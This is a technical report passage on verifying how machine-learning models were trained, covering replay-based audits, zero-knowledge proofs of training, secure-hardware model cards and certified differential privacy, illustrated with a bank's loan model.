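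$$M(d,W)=\text{average loss on held-out texts}-\text{loss on }d.$$

A high value means the model predicts $d$ unusually well. On average, this value peaks at the first checkpoint after the model has trained on $d$, then slowly declines. If the texts declared for a segment show no such peak, the trainer probably didn't use them in that segment. Testing 1% of the texts takes about 1.3% as much computation as the original training run.

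The experiments used a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights and published checkpoints of other models with up to a billion weights. The tests detected transcripts that joined two different runs or filled a gap with invented checkpoints. They also distinguished honest segments from ones in which the trainer had skipped as little as 5% of the declared data.

Undeclared data are much harder to detect, because the verifier can't test for texts it doesn't know about. In one experiment, the trainer secretly added 5% computer code to a single segment. The memorisation test showed nothing unusual, but the weights had moved suspiciously far in that segment, and repeating it revealed the difference. Choi and colleagues describe their method as "not provably robust". A smaller addition in a few segments would escape detection, so they warn that the method can't yet find copyright violations or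 backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers.

### Training Witnesses

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, September 2026) presents a system that detects undeclared data by recording every training step and replaying a random sample. The trainer's own machine replays the steps, so the verifier only has to check the resulting record.

Saving all the weights after each step would be far too slow, so the system stores a hash of a sketch, a much smaller set of numbers calculated from the weights. It calculates the sketch by multiplying each weight matrix by a fixed random matrix with only a few columns. For example, if a row of weights is $(3,6,9)$ and the random matrix has the single column $(1,2,2)$, the sketch is $3+12+18=33$. Changing any one weight changes the sketch. To keep it at 33, a cheater has to change at least two weights in ways that cancel, such as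 raising the first by 2 and lowering the second by 1. If the random matrix has $l$ columns, a cheater has to change at least $l+1$ weights in the same row to keep that row's sketch the same.

For each step, the record contains sketches of the weights before and after, hashes of the training data, and a fingerprint of the optimizer's state (the running averages that many training methods use to set the size of each weight change). Each entry also includes a hash of the previous entry and a signature made with a single-use key. Altering or removing an entry later would break this chain of hashes.

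The system records each step before using a pseudorandom number to determine whether to replay it, so the trainer can't cheat only in steps that nobody will check. In the tests, each step had a 1% chance of being replayed. To replay a step, the system restores the weights and optimizer state from before the step and runs the declared update program on the recorded data. It then compares the sketch, the full optimizer state and one randomly chosen weight with the originals. The system also measures the size of the update program, because a trainer could otherwise hide undeclared data in the code.

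A verifier can use the finished record to check whether the trainer used a particular text (an inclusion query) or left it out (an exclusion query). For example, a developer might claim to have left out the questions in a test. These checks are possible because the record contains a hash of every sequence of a certain length in the training data. A search finds only exact matches, so it would miss a reworded copy of a test question. The hashes could also be a problem for the bank, because somebody who already knew a customer's full record might be able to confirm that it was in the training data.

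Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. For a model with 2.02 billion weights on two GPUs, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. In tests with a smaller model, the system reliably detected added data, but the method of Choi and colleagues did not.

All of this relies on a sealed program that runs on the trainer's machine, makes the signatures and oversees the replays. Its code is scrambled, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't alter it, imitate it or extract its secrets. A trainer who did any of these could sign a false record. The evidence for this assumption is thin. Liu and Sharma gave an AI coding agent eight hours to produce a false record that would pass, and it failed, but they didn't commission a professional security audit. In principle, a cryptographic proof that the program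 ran correctly could replace the scrambled code, but it would be slower. A regulator might accept the sealed program for a bank's loan model, but a government would be rash to accept it from a rival state with a large intelligence service.

### How much a small sample catches

Suppose the system replays each step with probability 1% and always recognises a false step when it replays one. A run with $k$ false steps then escapes detection with probability $0.99^k$, so the probability of catching it is

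$$1-0.99^k.$$

| False steps | Probability of detection |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 299 | 95% |
| 500 | 99.3% |

A trainer who falsifies 500 steps is almost sure to be caught whether the run has 10,000 steps or a million, because the length of the run doesn't appear in the formula. Sampling is therefore good at exposing a trainer who skipped a large part of the work or used undeclared data throughout, but poor at finding a brief intervention. In their experiments on undeclared data, Liu and Sharma spread the additions evenly over the run. A trainer who put them all into ten steps would have a 90% chance of escaping detection, though ten steps may not be enough to teach the model much.

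As in the accuracy audits, repeated attempts weaken the guarantee, so the verifier has to count every abandoned run as a failure. Otherwise a trainer with 500 false steps per run would pass the check after about 150 attempts on average.

The guarantee that Liu and Sharma prove is weaker than the table suggests, because a replay doesn't compare all the weights. If a cheater finds changes that leave the sketch the same, the replay exposes them only if the one randomly chosen weight it compares is among those changed. Suppose each false step alters 1% of the weights in this way. The chance of catching any one step is then 1% of 1%, and a cheater who takes 500 false steps is caught only 4.9% of the time. Such changes may be hard to find in practice. Liu and Sharma tried to alter a trained model with 100 million weights without changing its sketch, and comparing sketches still detected every altered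 model they report.

### Other ways to sample and compare

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for companies that pay someone else to adapt an existing model. It looks for deviations in the gradients, which determine how training changes each weight. The provider commits to its checkpoints, and a random draw then selects some of the intervals between them. Members of a committee repeat the training in these intervals and calculate the gradients at the end of each, once with the provider's weights and once with their own. To decide how much difference to allow, Su and colleagues ran honest training on ten types of GPU and measured how far the gradients differed. They compare the whole distribution of differences because an average could hide a large change to a few weights.

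OVIG was tested on language, vision and image-generation models, including Qwen3-4B, a language model with about 4 billion weights. None of the five kinds of attack tested succeeded, including one that tried to change selected predictions while keeping the gradients within the permitted range. On Qwen3-4B, checking added 14.3% to the computation, not counting the initial measurements on different GPUs. The provider needed to keep a checkpoint only every 2,000 steps. OVIG relies on most of the committee being honest, and it is designed to detect only deviations that push the gradients outside the permitted range.

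SciCheck, whose random checks of segments came up earlier, adds a statistical test of the whole run. The verifier trains a reference model and compares its gradient statistics with those the trainer reports. This catches some crude tampering, but it can't recognise a trainer who stops early and fills the rest of the log with slightly altered copies of genuine statistics. Only repeating segments exposes that. If a share $s$ of the segments is fabricated and the verifier repeats $k$ of them, the probability of detection is at least

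$$1-(1-s)^k.$$

If 10% of a run's segments are fabricated, checking ten segments gives a 65% chance of catching the fabrication, and checking 29 gives a 95% chance. In the experiments with ten segments, the check caught between 51% and 69% of such runs, depending on the type of model. The formula also assumes that the trainer can't see which segments are drawn until it has committed the entire run. If the trainer learns partway through that the verifier has no more segments to draw, it can fabricate the rest without being caught.

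The verifier must also check that each segment starts with the weights at which the previous one ended, and that the last segment ends with the submitted model. As described, SciCheck doesn't require this, so a trainer could commit segments from an honest run and submit a different model. Comparing the committed hashes would prevent this. Repeating ten segments took less than 1.5 seconds, but the tested models had at most 500,000 weights. Because the verifier also needs a reference model, the whole procedure took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining.

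The regulator hardly needs to sample when the model is as small as a loan model. It can repeat the whole run on the same type of GPU the bank used and compare every weight. An exact match would establish that the declared records and procedure produce this model, but the model can still be harmful if the records are bad. The bigger problem is that the regulator has to see the records, code and weights. A zero-knowledge proof of training would let the bank keep them secret but requires far more computation.

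## Proving a training run without revealing it

In a zero-knowledge proof of training, a developer commits to its training data and weights, then proves, without revealing either, that running the declared procedure on that data produces those weights. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that the procedure normally stays public because it determines which checks the verifier runs. This may deter developers whose trade secrets lie in the procedure from using such proofs.

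### One training step as equations

These proof systems work with additions and multiplications of whole numbers, so the bank must first express its training run in that form. For example, a tiny loan model might have a single weight, $w=0.33$, and predict repayment as $wx$. The next training record has $x=1.25$ and $y=0$, which means the borrower defaulted. If the loss is half the squared error and the learning rate is 0.1, the training step changes $w$ to $w-0.1\,(wx-y)\,x$.

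In fixed-point arithmetic, every number has the same number of decimal places, in this case two. The computer stores 0.33 as 33 and 1.25 as 125. Their product, 4125, stands for 0.4125, so the computer drops the last two digits and keeps 41. An equation with a remainder can express this:

| Part of the step | Calculation | In whole numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass: prediction | $wx$ | $33\cdot125=41\cdot100+25$ |
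| Forward pass: error | $wx-y$ | $41-0=41$ |
| Backward pass: gradient | $(wx-y)\,x$ | $41\cdot125=51\cdot100+25$ |
| Update: size of the change | $0.1\times$ gradient | $10\cdot51=5\cdot100+10$ |
| Update: new weight | $w-$ change | $33-5=28$ |

The new weight is 0.28. The bank commits to all these numbers and proves that they satisfy the equations. A real step has the same parts but uses large matrices of weights and a batch of records. The bank must also prove that the records in the batch belong to the committed dataset and that it used them in the declared order.

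The equations alone don't stop a dishonest bank from claiming a prediction of 0.90, since $33\cdot125$ also equals $90\cdot100-4875$. The proof therefore needs a range check, which shows that the remainder lies between 0 and 99. According to *ZKBoost*, earlier proofs of training had similar gaps. A cheater could exploit one to reverse the result of a comparison, so that a decision tree would pass verification even though its questions weren't the best ones.

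ReLU is neither an addition nor a multiplication. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *zkDL*, split each input $z$ into its absolute value $a$ and a sign $s$, which is 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones. Three equations then cover both passes:

$$z=a\,(2s-1),\qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(z)=a\,s,\qquad g_{\text{before}}=g_{\text{after}}\,s.$$

The third equation passes the gradient back through a ReLU only if its input was positive. For $z=-3$, the prover uses $a=3$ and $s=0$, and the output is 0. Without a range check on $a$, the prover could instead use $a=-3$ and $s=1$, which also satisfy the first equation but give an output of $-3$.

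Most training uses floating-point numbers, which fit this scheme badly because their rounding rules take many equations to express and honest runs can differ between machines. Most proofs of training therefore use fixed-point numbers. The bank must then train its model in fixed-point arithmetic too, or the proof will be about a different model from the one the bank uses. ZKBoost reports that the fixed-point version of XGBoost was within one percentage point of the standard version's accuracy in every configuration tested.

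### Sumcheck and lookups

One training step of a large model produces far too many equations for the verifier to check one by one. Most come from matrix multiplications, where each entry of the result is a long sum of products. The verifier can use sumcheck to test these sums without adding up their terms.

Suppose the prover has committed to four numbers, 3, 5, 2 and 7, and claims that their sum is 17. Label them with two binary digits, so that $f(0,0)=3$, $f(0,1)=5$, $f(1,0)=2$ and $f(1,1)=7$. The following formula gives these four values, but it also accepts inputs other than 0 and 1:

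$$f(a,b)=3(1-a)(1-b)+5(1-a)b+2a(1-b)+7ab.$$

1. The prover sends the formula for $f(a,0)+f(a,1)$, which is $8+a$. The verifier checks that its values at $a=0$ and $a=1$ add up to 17, then picks a random number, say $a=4$. The prover now has to show that $f(4,0)+f(4,1)=12$.
2. The prover sends the formula for $f(4,b)$, which is $-1+14b$. The verifier checks that its values at $b=0$ and $b=1$ add up to 12, then picks another random number, say $b=10$, and gets 139.
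3. The prover uses its commitment to prove that $f(4,10)$ is indeed 139.

A prover who claimed a sum of 18 would have to send a false formula in the first round, such as $8+2a$. This matches the true formula only at $a=0$, so after the verifier picks a random value for $a$, the prover almost certainly has to defend a false claim about a smaller sum. After the last round, the false claim is about a single value, and the verifier detects it by checking it against the commitment. The zero-knowledge version also disguises the messages, which would otherwise leak information about the secret numbers.

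For exponentials and similar functions, the prover has to show that every input-output pair in its computation appears in a table of permitted pairs. One such lookup method first turns each pair into a single number. If the computation used entry 2 twice and entry 5 once, the prover shows that

$$\frac{1}{X+2}+\frac{1}{X+2}+\frac{1}{X+5}=\frac{2}{X+2}+\frac{1}{X+5}$$

at a random value of $X$. The left side has one term for each use, and the right side has one term for each table entry, multiplied by how often the computation used it. If the computation had used a 9 that isn't in the table, the two sides could agree at only a few values of $X$, whatever counts the prover claimed.

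### From one step to a whole run

The proof for one step ends with a commitment to the new weights, and the proof for the next step starts from that commitment. Checking 100,000 separate proofs would burden the verifier, so *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) uses recursion in a system called Kaizen. Checking a proof is itself a computation, so the next proof can cover it. The proof for step 2 establishes that step 2 was correct and that step 1 had a valid proof. The verifier only needs to check the last proof, which covers the whole run. *SUMMER* (Li and Fan, 2025) uses recursion for recurrent networks, which process a sequence one element at a time.

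zkDL saves work in a different way. Its prover commits to the values on both sides of every ReLU, so the proof doesn't have to follow the order in which training happened. The prover can stack matrix multiplications of the same shape from different layers and steps, then prove them together. Stacking a thousand of them adds only about ten rounds of sumcheck to the proof for one.

### What the proofs cost

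Garg and colleagues presented an early practical proof of training in 2023, for logistic regression. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) gives its running time as 72 seconds for one pass through 262,144 records, including the training itself. The table compares it with three systems for neural networks. The last column shows how long 100,000 steps would take at the same rate, if the prover worked on one step at a time.

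| Work | Model | Time per step | 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues (2023) | Logistic regression, 1,024 inputs | about 0.6 s | about 15 hours |
| Sun and colleagues (2023) | 8 layers, 10 million weights | under 1 s | under 28 hours |
| Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2024) | VGG-11, an image classifier | about 15 min | 2.9 years |
| VeriLoRA (2026) | Language models, 3 to 13 billion weights | 122 to 249 s | 141 to 288 days |

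The times come from different hardware and batch sizes, so they don't show which system is best. VeriLoRA can handle such large models only because it is limited to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. For a 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix, this addition might be the product of a 4,096-by-8 matrix and an 8-by-4,096 matrix, so training adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

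VeriLoRA's developers report that proving a training step takes about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Xia and colleagues, one of whom also worked on VeriLoRA, ran it on models with 7 and 13 billion weights. A proof took between 38 and 327 seconds, depending on the model and the length of the text. For the smaller model, this was 5,000 to 11,100 times as long as an ordinary step. For the larger model, a proof for texts of 2,048 tokens needed more than 40 gigabytes of memory, so it didn't fit on one of their two types of graphics processor.

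Once the weights at each step are known, different processors can prove different steps at the same time, so a developer wouldn't have to wait 141 days. At VeriLoRA's published rate, a thousand processors could prove 100,000 steps in three and a half to seven hours. At $2 per processor-hour, this would cost about $7,000 to $14,000, plus the cost of linking the steps. The fine-tuning itself would cost only $7 to $14. A company might well accept a thousandfold overhead on a bill that small, but at the same ratio, proving a $100 million training run would cost $100 billion.

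Training is much easier to prove if the bank's loan model consists of decision trees. ZKBoost needed 22 minutes on a single processor thread to prove the training of 100 trees on records of about 30,000 credit-card customers. It saves time by proving only that each question in the finished trees was the best one available for the records that reached it, rather than repeating the training. The prover and verifier exchanged 61 gigabytes of data, and over a slower connection the proof took 38 minutes. The proof is interactive, so it convinces only a verifier who takes part, and the bank would have to repeat it for a second regulator.

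### Proofs that a model is close to the optimum

For some kinds of model, successful training can produce only one result, so the bank doesn't have to prove what happened at each step. In *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) show how to prove that a model is close to the best one for the committed data, however the prover found it.

This works if the loss is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, as it is for logistic regression with a standard penalty on large weights. Let $w^*$ be the lowest point. The slope there is zero, and suppose it grows by at least $\mu$ for every unit of distance from $w^*$. Then

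$$\lVert w-w^*\rVert\le\frac{\lVert\nabla L(w)\rVert}{\mu},$$

where $\nabla L(w)$ is the gradient of the loss at the finished weights. If the slope is almost zero, the bottom of the bowl must be near. The bank therefore needs to prove only the size of this gradient, which takes one pass through the data instead of the many passes in a training run.

For example, if the gradient has size 0.001 and $\mu=0.1$, the weights are within 0.01 of the optimum. If the vector describing each applicant has length at most 5, the model's score differs from the best model's by at most 0.05, so only applicants whose score is within 0.05 of the cut-off could get a different decision.

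This kind of proof ties the weights to the committed data, as a training proof does, but it describes only the finished model, like a proof of a targeted property, so it doesn't show which seed or how many steps the bank used. It is stronger than a training proof in one respect. A bank that proves an exact training run may have tried a thousand random seeds and kept the model it liked best, but the choice of seed hardly matters if the bank has to prove that its model is close to the only optimum. The method doesn't carry over directly to deep networks, because their loss can be flat in many places far from the best solution.

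### A proposal for frontier models

Critics have judged proofs of training impractical for the largest models. Shavit wrote in 2023 that they couldn't efficiently handle long sequences of updates to models with billions of weights. In 2025 Baker and colleagues estimated the overhead at about 500,000 times the cost of training, which would come to $50 trillion for a $100 million run. In June 2026 Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, accepted these judgements for existing systems but argued that a different design could be far cheaper. Their developer would prove only small parts of the run, which an auditor picks at random:

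1. Before training, the developer publishes a hash that fixes the training specification, the dataset and the starting weights.
2. The auditor picks random records, and the developer proves one complete training step on them. This ties the published hash to a real computation.
3. During training, the processors hash six intermediate results in each layer at every step. Devices on the network cables also hash the traffic between machines, so the developer can't simply invent a consistent set of hashes.
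4. The auditor picks steps and individual numbers to check. The developer repeats the relevant calculations and proves in zero knowledge that these numbers match the hashes and follow from the specification.

The specification stays secret, unlike in most proofs of training. The proofs would also cover the floating-point arithmetic that the processors really used. One multiplication and addition then takes about 90 equations, because they have to describe how the processor rounds. Ordinary sumcheck no longer works, since it relies on sums that don't depend on the order of the terms. The auditor instead checks 4,605 random entries of each matrix product. If 1% of the entries are wrong, the probability of missing all of them is

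$$0.99^{4605}\approx10^{-20}.$$

If only 0.1% of the entries are wrong, the probability that the errors go undetected rises to 1%. A single wrong entry in a matrix of 33 million would almost certainly go undetected.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimated the cost for a $100 million run on the scale of Llama 3.1 405B, a language model with 405 billion weights:

| Item | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
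| Making the run exactly repeatable | $1.6–8.2 million | Measured on a 7-billion-weight model |
| Hashing during training | $0.5–1.5 million | Estimate |
| Checks: mostly single operations, with ten complete steps | $0.3 million | Estimate |
| Alternative: 500 to 1,000 complete steps | $7–14 million | Estimate |

The headline overhead of 2% to 10% of the training budget is for the less thorough set of checks. With the more thorough set, the total would be 9% to 24%. Even the more thorough set would probably miss a brief intervention, because it covers only a random sample of steps. If a developer falsified ten of 100,000 steps, checking 500 complete steps at random would have only a 4.9% chance of including at least one of them.

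A limit on total computation is much cheaper to check, at an estimated $15,000 to $25,000. The European AI Act uses a threshold of $10^{25}$ operations to identify general-purpose models with systemic risk. Under the proposal, the developer commits to a maximum in advance, and each proof updates a running total. Extra training steps would produce extra network traffic. If the developer secretly used twice the declared amount of data, seven random checks of the training inputs would have a 99% chance of revealing it. The checks wouldn't reveal a second run on machines the auditor doesn't know about.

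Much of this design doesn't exist yet. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 open problems and estimate that a proof of concept would take about 36 months. They think the riskiest problem is producing a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass in the processors' own floating-point arithmetic, which nobody has demonstrated even for a transformer with a million weights. If this is impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol.

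Honest developers could also fail the checks, because they couldn't prove that a step was correct if a processor silently made an error during it. A run of this size could contain 100 to 1,000 such errors, and a dishonest developer might pass off deliberate changes as hardware faults. Storage is also limited. A snapshot of the weights takes up about 810 gigabytes, so keeping one for each of 100,000 steps would require 81 million gigabytes. The plan is to keep only the last 100, so checking an earlier step would mean replaying the run from an older checkpoint.

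The design also covers only the initial training of dense models, which use all their weights for every token, and only within one data centre. It doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Both are important for current frontier models.

In October 2026, Liang and colleagues still judged that current techniques couldn't practically prove every backward pass in the training of a large language model. The June proposal is designed to avoid proving every pass, but it would have to prove some, so its optimistic assessment is still a prediction. By November, Xia and colleagues cited the proposal under a more cautious title, "Proposals and challenges for zero-knowledge verification of frontier AI training".

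### Proofs that tolerate rounding

A version of sumcheck that tolerated rounding errors could greatly reduce the work required by the June proposal, because the auditor would no longer have to check matrix entries one at a time. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that it would reduce the largest part of the proving work by a factor of 10 to 100. Bitan and colleagues presented an approximate sumcheck in 2026. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, November 2026) extended the idea from single sums to whole computations made of additions and multiplications.

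Their proofs test whether a claimed result $y$ is close to the exact result $C(x)$, which nobody calculates. They use two tolerances, $\Delta_0<\Delta$. An honest prover always passes if $|y-C(x)|\le\Delta_0$, and any prover fails with high probability if $|y-C(x)|>\Delta$. If the error falls between the two tolerances, neither outcome is guaranteed.

Each check in such a proof has to allow a small error, and a dishonest prover could try to shrink a large error a little at every check until it is small enough to pass. Das and colleagues prevent this by setting the tolerance for the last check first and working backwards, so a result that is off by more than $\Delta$ will almost certainly fail the last check.

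This result is so far theoretical and would be hard to apply to a whole training run. The precision that Das and colleagues show to be sufficient grows roughly in proportion to the number of operations that must run in sequence, and 100,000 training steps contain an enormous number of them. A developer could keep the precision manageable by proving each step separately. But a dishonest developer could then add small permitted errors at every step, which might add up to a noticeably different model.

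### Signed cards from secure hardware

Secure hardware avoids most of this computation. Many developers publish model cards, short documents that describe a model's training data, settings and test results, but readers have to trust the developer that they are accurate. Duddu and colleagues built Laminator, which uses secure hardware to produce model cards with signatures that a verifier can check.

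The training program runs inside a sealed environment on an Intel processor. The environment signs a statement that ties the finished model to the dataset, the model's design and the training settings. A second program can measure the model's accuracy and have the environment sign the result. If both statements contain the same hash of the weights, the regulator can conclude that the model trained on the stated dataset achieved the stated accuracy. An outside body can add a signed certificate for facts that no computation can establish, such as where the data came from.

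Duddu and colleagues expect the signatures to add negligible overhead to a program already running in secure hardware. Their estimate excludes the overhead of moving the training into secure hardware, but even a doubling would be far smaller than a thousandfold overhead.

In return, the regulator has to trust Intel, which certifies the keys that sign the cards. Anyone who extracted such a key could sign a card for a training run that never took place. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object that only a handful of companies make such chips, and they estimate that special verification chips would take six to ten years to develop and install. Their own proposal only partly avoids the problem, because its early version relies on network cards identified by a built-in key, while the later version uses devices that belong to the auditor.

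For a loan model made of decision trees, the bank can produce the zero-knowledge proof in less than an hour, so the regulator doesn't have to trust a chip maker.

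## Privacy: a property of the training procedure

A loan model can leak information about the customers whose records the bank used to train it. In a membership inference attack, an outsider studies the model's answers to guess whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Other attacks reconstruct parts of the records. A regulator might therefore want proof that the model reveals little about any one customer.

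The standard way to define such a limit is differential privacy. It compares two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in a single record. A training procedure $A$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $E$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[A(D)\in E]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D')\in E]+\delta.$$

Replacing one customer's record can therefore make an outcome at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely, apart from a small allowance $\delta$. Developers often set $\delta$ to about one divided by the number of records.

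The value of $\varepsilon$ limits how well an attacker can guess which of two equally likely records the bank used, even if the attacker knows every other record and sees the finished weights. The table shows the highest possible chance of guessing right when $\delta$ is negligible.

| $\varepsilon$ | $e^{\varepsilon}$ | Best possible chance of a correct guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 1.2 | 54.5% |
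| 0.55 | 1.7 | 63.4% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73.1% |
| 2.92 | 18.5 | 94.9% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% |

The limit also covers anything the bank later calculates from the weights, including its lending decisions, but it doesn't stop the model from learning general patterns. If the model learns that people with three missed payments usually default, that counts against any customer with three missed payments, whether or not their record was in the training data.

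### Why the weights can't settle the question

Differential privacy depends on the probability of every model a training procedure could have produced, not only the one it did. Suppose the bank's model has a single weight, 0.28. If the bank chose this number without looking at any data, its procedure is perfectly private, with $\varepsilon=0$. If it calculated the number from its customers' records without adding noise, the procedure is not differentially private for any finite $\varepsilon$. The weight is the same in both cases, so the regulator cannot determine from it which procedure the bank used.

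Privacy is a single chosen property, like accuracy or robustness, but a proof of it has to cover the training run.

### Private gradient descent

The usual method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. According to *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026), Google and Meta have both used it, and Google has trained a language model, VaultGemma, with differential privacy. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) gives the formulas for one training step. The program first calculates a separate gradient $g_i$ for each record in the batch and shortens any that is longer than a fixed limit $C$:

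$$\bar g_i=g_i\cdot\min\!\left(1,\frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\right).$$

This step, known as clipping, limits how far any one record can move the weights. The program then adds random noise $z$ to the sum and updates the weights:

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\frac{\eta}{b}\Big(\sum_i\bar g_i+z\Big),\qquad z\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2I).$$

Here $b$ is the batch size, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise relative to $C$.

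For example, take a model with two weights, a batch of two records and $C=1$. A gradient of $(3,4)$ has length 5, so clipping shortens it to $(0.6,0.8)$. A gradient of $(0.3,0.4)$ has length 0.5, so clipping leaves it unchanged. The sum is $(0.9,1.2)$. If the noise is $(0.5,-0.7)$, the total is $(1.4,0.5)$. Dividing by the batch size gives $(0.7,0.25)$, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the weights change by $(-0.07,-0.025)$.

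Every step leaks a little, so someone has to add up the leakage over the whole run. One common method measures the cost $\varepsilon_t(\alpha)$ of step $t$ on a scale that depends on a number $\alpha>1$. Costs on the same scale simply add up, and the total converts back to

$$\varepsilon=\min_{\alpha>1}\left(\sum_t\varepsilon_t(\alpha)+\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\alpha-1}\right).$$

Suppose every step uses all the records, and the noise is ten times as large as the biggest change one record can cause. Then $\varepsilon_t(\alpha)=\alpha/200$. With $\delta=10^{-5}$, one step gives $\varepsilon\approx0.48$ and 100 steps give $\varepsilon\approx5.3$, so $\varepsilon$ grows only about elevenfold when the number of steps grows a hundredfold. Using a small random batch at each step lowers $\varepsilon$ further, because most steps then don't use a given customer's records. This reduction depends on the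 batches being random and secret.

### Proving that the noise was random

*Confidential-DPproof* (Shamsabadi, Tan and colleagues, 2024) shows how a bank can prove in zero knowledge that it followed this algorithm. The bank and the verifier first agree on all settings, including $C$, $\sigma$, the batch size and the number of steps. The bank then commits to its data and proves that every batch selection, gradient, clipping operation, noise value and weight update is correct, using equations like those for an ordinary training step.

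The noise needs extra protection. A bank that chose its own noise could pick values close to zero to get a more accurate model. A regulator who chose the noise could use it to infer information about the customers. The two sides therefore create the random seed together:

1. The bank picks a secret random number $k$ and commits to it.
2. The regulator sends a random number $r$.
3. The bank combines the two bit by bit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. If $k=0110$ and $r=1011$, the seed is $1101$.

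The bank can't steer the seed because it fixed $k$ before it saw $r$, and the regulator doesn't know the seed because it never learns $k$. A standard generator expands the seed into uniform random numbers between 0 and 1. The proof then covers the formula $\sqrt{-2\ln u_1}\,\cos(2\pi u_2)$, which turns two of these numbers, $u_1$ and $u_2$, into a normally distributed one.

A bank that disliked the resulting model could still restart training with a new seed, but the regulator takes part in every attempt, so it can count them.

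The system reached these results on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with $\delta=10^{-5}$:

| Data | Certified $\varepsilon$ | Test accuracy | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.18 | 80% | 4 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.28 | 88% | 25 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.55 | 91% | about 100 hours |
| MNIST | 0.74 | 98% | about 100 hours |

Only the logistic regression in these models was trained privately. For CIFAR-10, a network already trained on public photographs turned each image into a list of numbers, and the logistic regression learned from those lists. The certificate therefore does not cover the people in the public photographs.

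A loan model could well be a logistic regression. At the speeds Shamsabadi and colleagues measured, a bank that uses 64 numbers per applicant could prove 1,000 training steps of 500 records each in about three hours.

The proof shows that the bank carried out the steps, but the value of $\varepsilon$ comes from a theorem about those steps. In the tested version, the program shuffles the records and cuts them into batches, but the theorem assumes that an independent coin toss decides whether each record joins a batch. Shamsabadi and colleagues say that switching to coin tosses would add almost no overhead. The theorem could also contain a mistake. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* presents a corrected analysis for several variants of the algorithm. If an analysis gave too low an $\varepsilon$, every certificate based on it would be wrong, even though the proofs of the steps would still be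 valid.

### Proofs that anyone can check

The certificate from Confidential-DPproof convinces only the auditor who took part. *VeriDP* (Abdolmaleki, Asadi and colleagues, 2026) produces one that anyone can check. It proves each training step separately, then recursively combines the proofs into one of about 4 kilobytes. It also proves that every record in a batch belongs to the committed dataset.

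The timings below are for 20 batches of 32 images on one processor core. The privacy level is $\varepsilon=2.92$ in each case.

| Network | Weights | Proving | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers, MNIST | 101,770 | 53 s | 3 ms |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 421,642 | 218 s | 2 ms |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 11.2 million | 86 min | 5 ms |

At this rate, proving one pass of ResNet18 through all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images would take nearly five days. Xia and colleagues identify memory as the system's main limit.

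Abdolmaleki and colleagues report no test accuracy for these networks. The omission matters because their formulas add the noise after averaging the batch instead of before. With 32 images per batch, that makes the noise 32 times as large as in the standard algorithm, which improves privacy but would make it much harder for a network to learn anything.

The VeriDP paper also argues that Confidential-DPproof could miss a violation in a single step. That seems wrong, because Confidential-DPproof's proof also covers every step. VeriDP's advantages are that its proofs are public and stay small however long the training run is.

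Its randomness is weaker, however, because the bank generates the seed without a regulator's input, from its own secret number, a hash of its commitment to that number, and details of the run. The bank can't change the number after committing to it, but it could try a thousand numbers beforehand and keep the one that leads to the most accurate model. A regulator should insist on both safeguards that Abdolmaleki and colleagues recommend: adding public randomness that the bank can't predict and allowing only one proof per declared run.

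The noise is also only approximately normal, because the proof system works with rounded numbers. Any difference from a true normal distribution adds to $\delta$. Abdolmaleki and colleagues argue that the addition is negligible at high enough precision, though their program takes sines and cosines from a table of only 256 angles. They acknowledge that the proof does not certify the privacy accounting or the choice of settings. A bank that tries 50 settings on its customers' data and keeps the best one leaks some information through that choice.

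Other researchers avoid proving every step. In *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025), the bank divides training into phases and proves that the gradient is small enough at the end of each. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* uses secure hardware instead of zero-knowledge proofs. *PAC to the Future* (2026) presents proofs for PAC privacy, a different definition, on the grounds that differential privacy makes models less useful at scale.

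### One record per person

Differential privacy protects a single record, so it fully protects a customer only if that customer has just one. Someone who has taken out ten loans may have ten records. To see how much protection remains, replace the ten records one at a time. Each replacement changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, so all ten together can change it by a factor of

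$$\left(e^{\varepsilon}\right)^{10}=e^{10\varepsilon}.$$

A certificate with $\varepsilon=1$ therefore guarantees only $\varepsilon=10$ for this customer. The attacker's best possible chance of a correct guess rises from 73.1% to 99.995%. The allowance $\delta$ grows as well, from $10^{-5}$ to

$$10^{-5}\,(1+e+e^2+\dots+e^9)\approx0.13.$$

These are worst-case limits, and the real leakage may be much smaller. But the certificate no longer rules out an almost certain identification.

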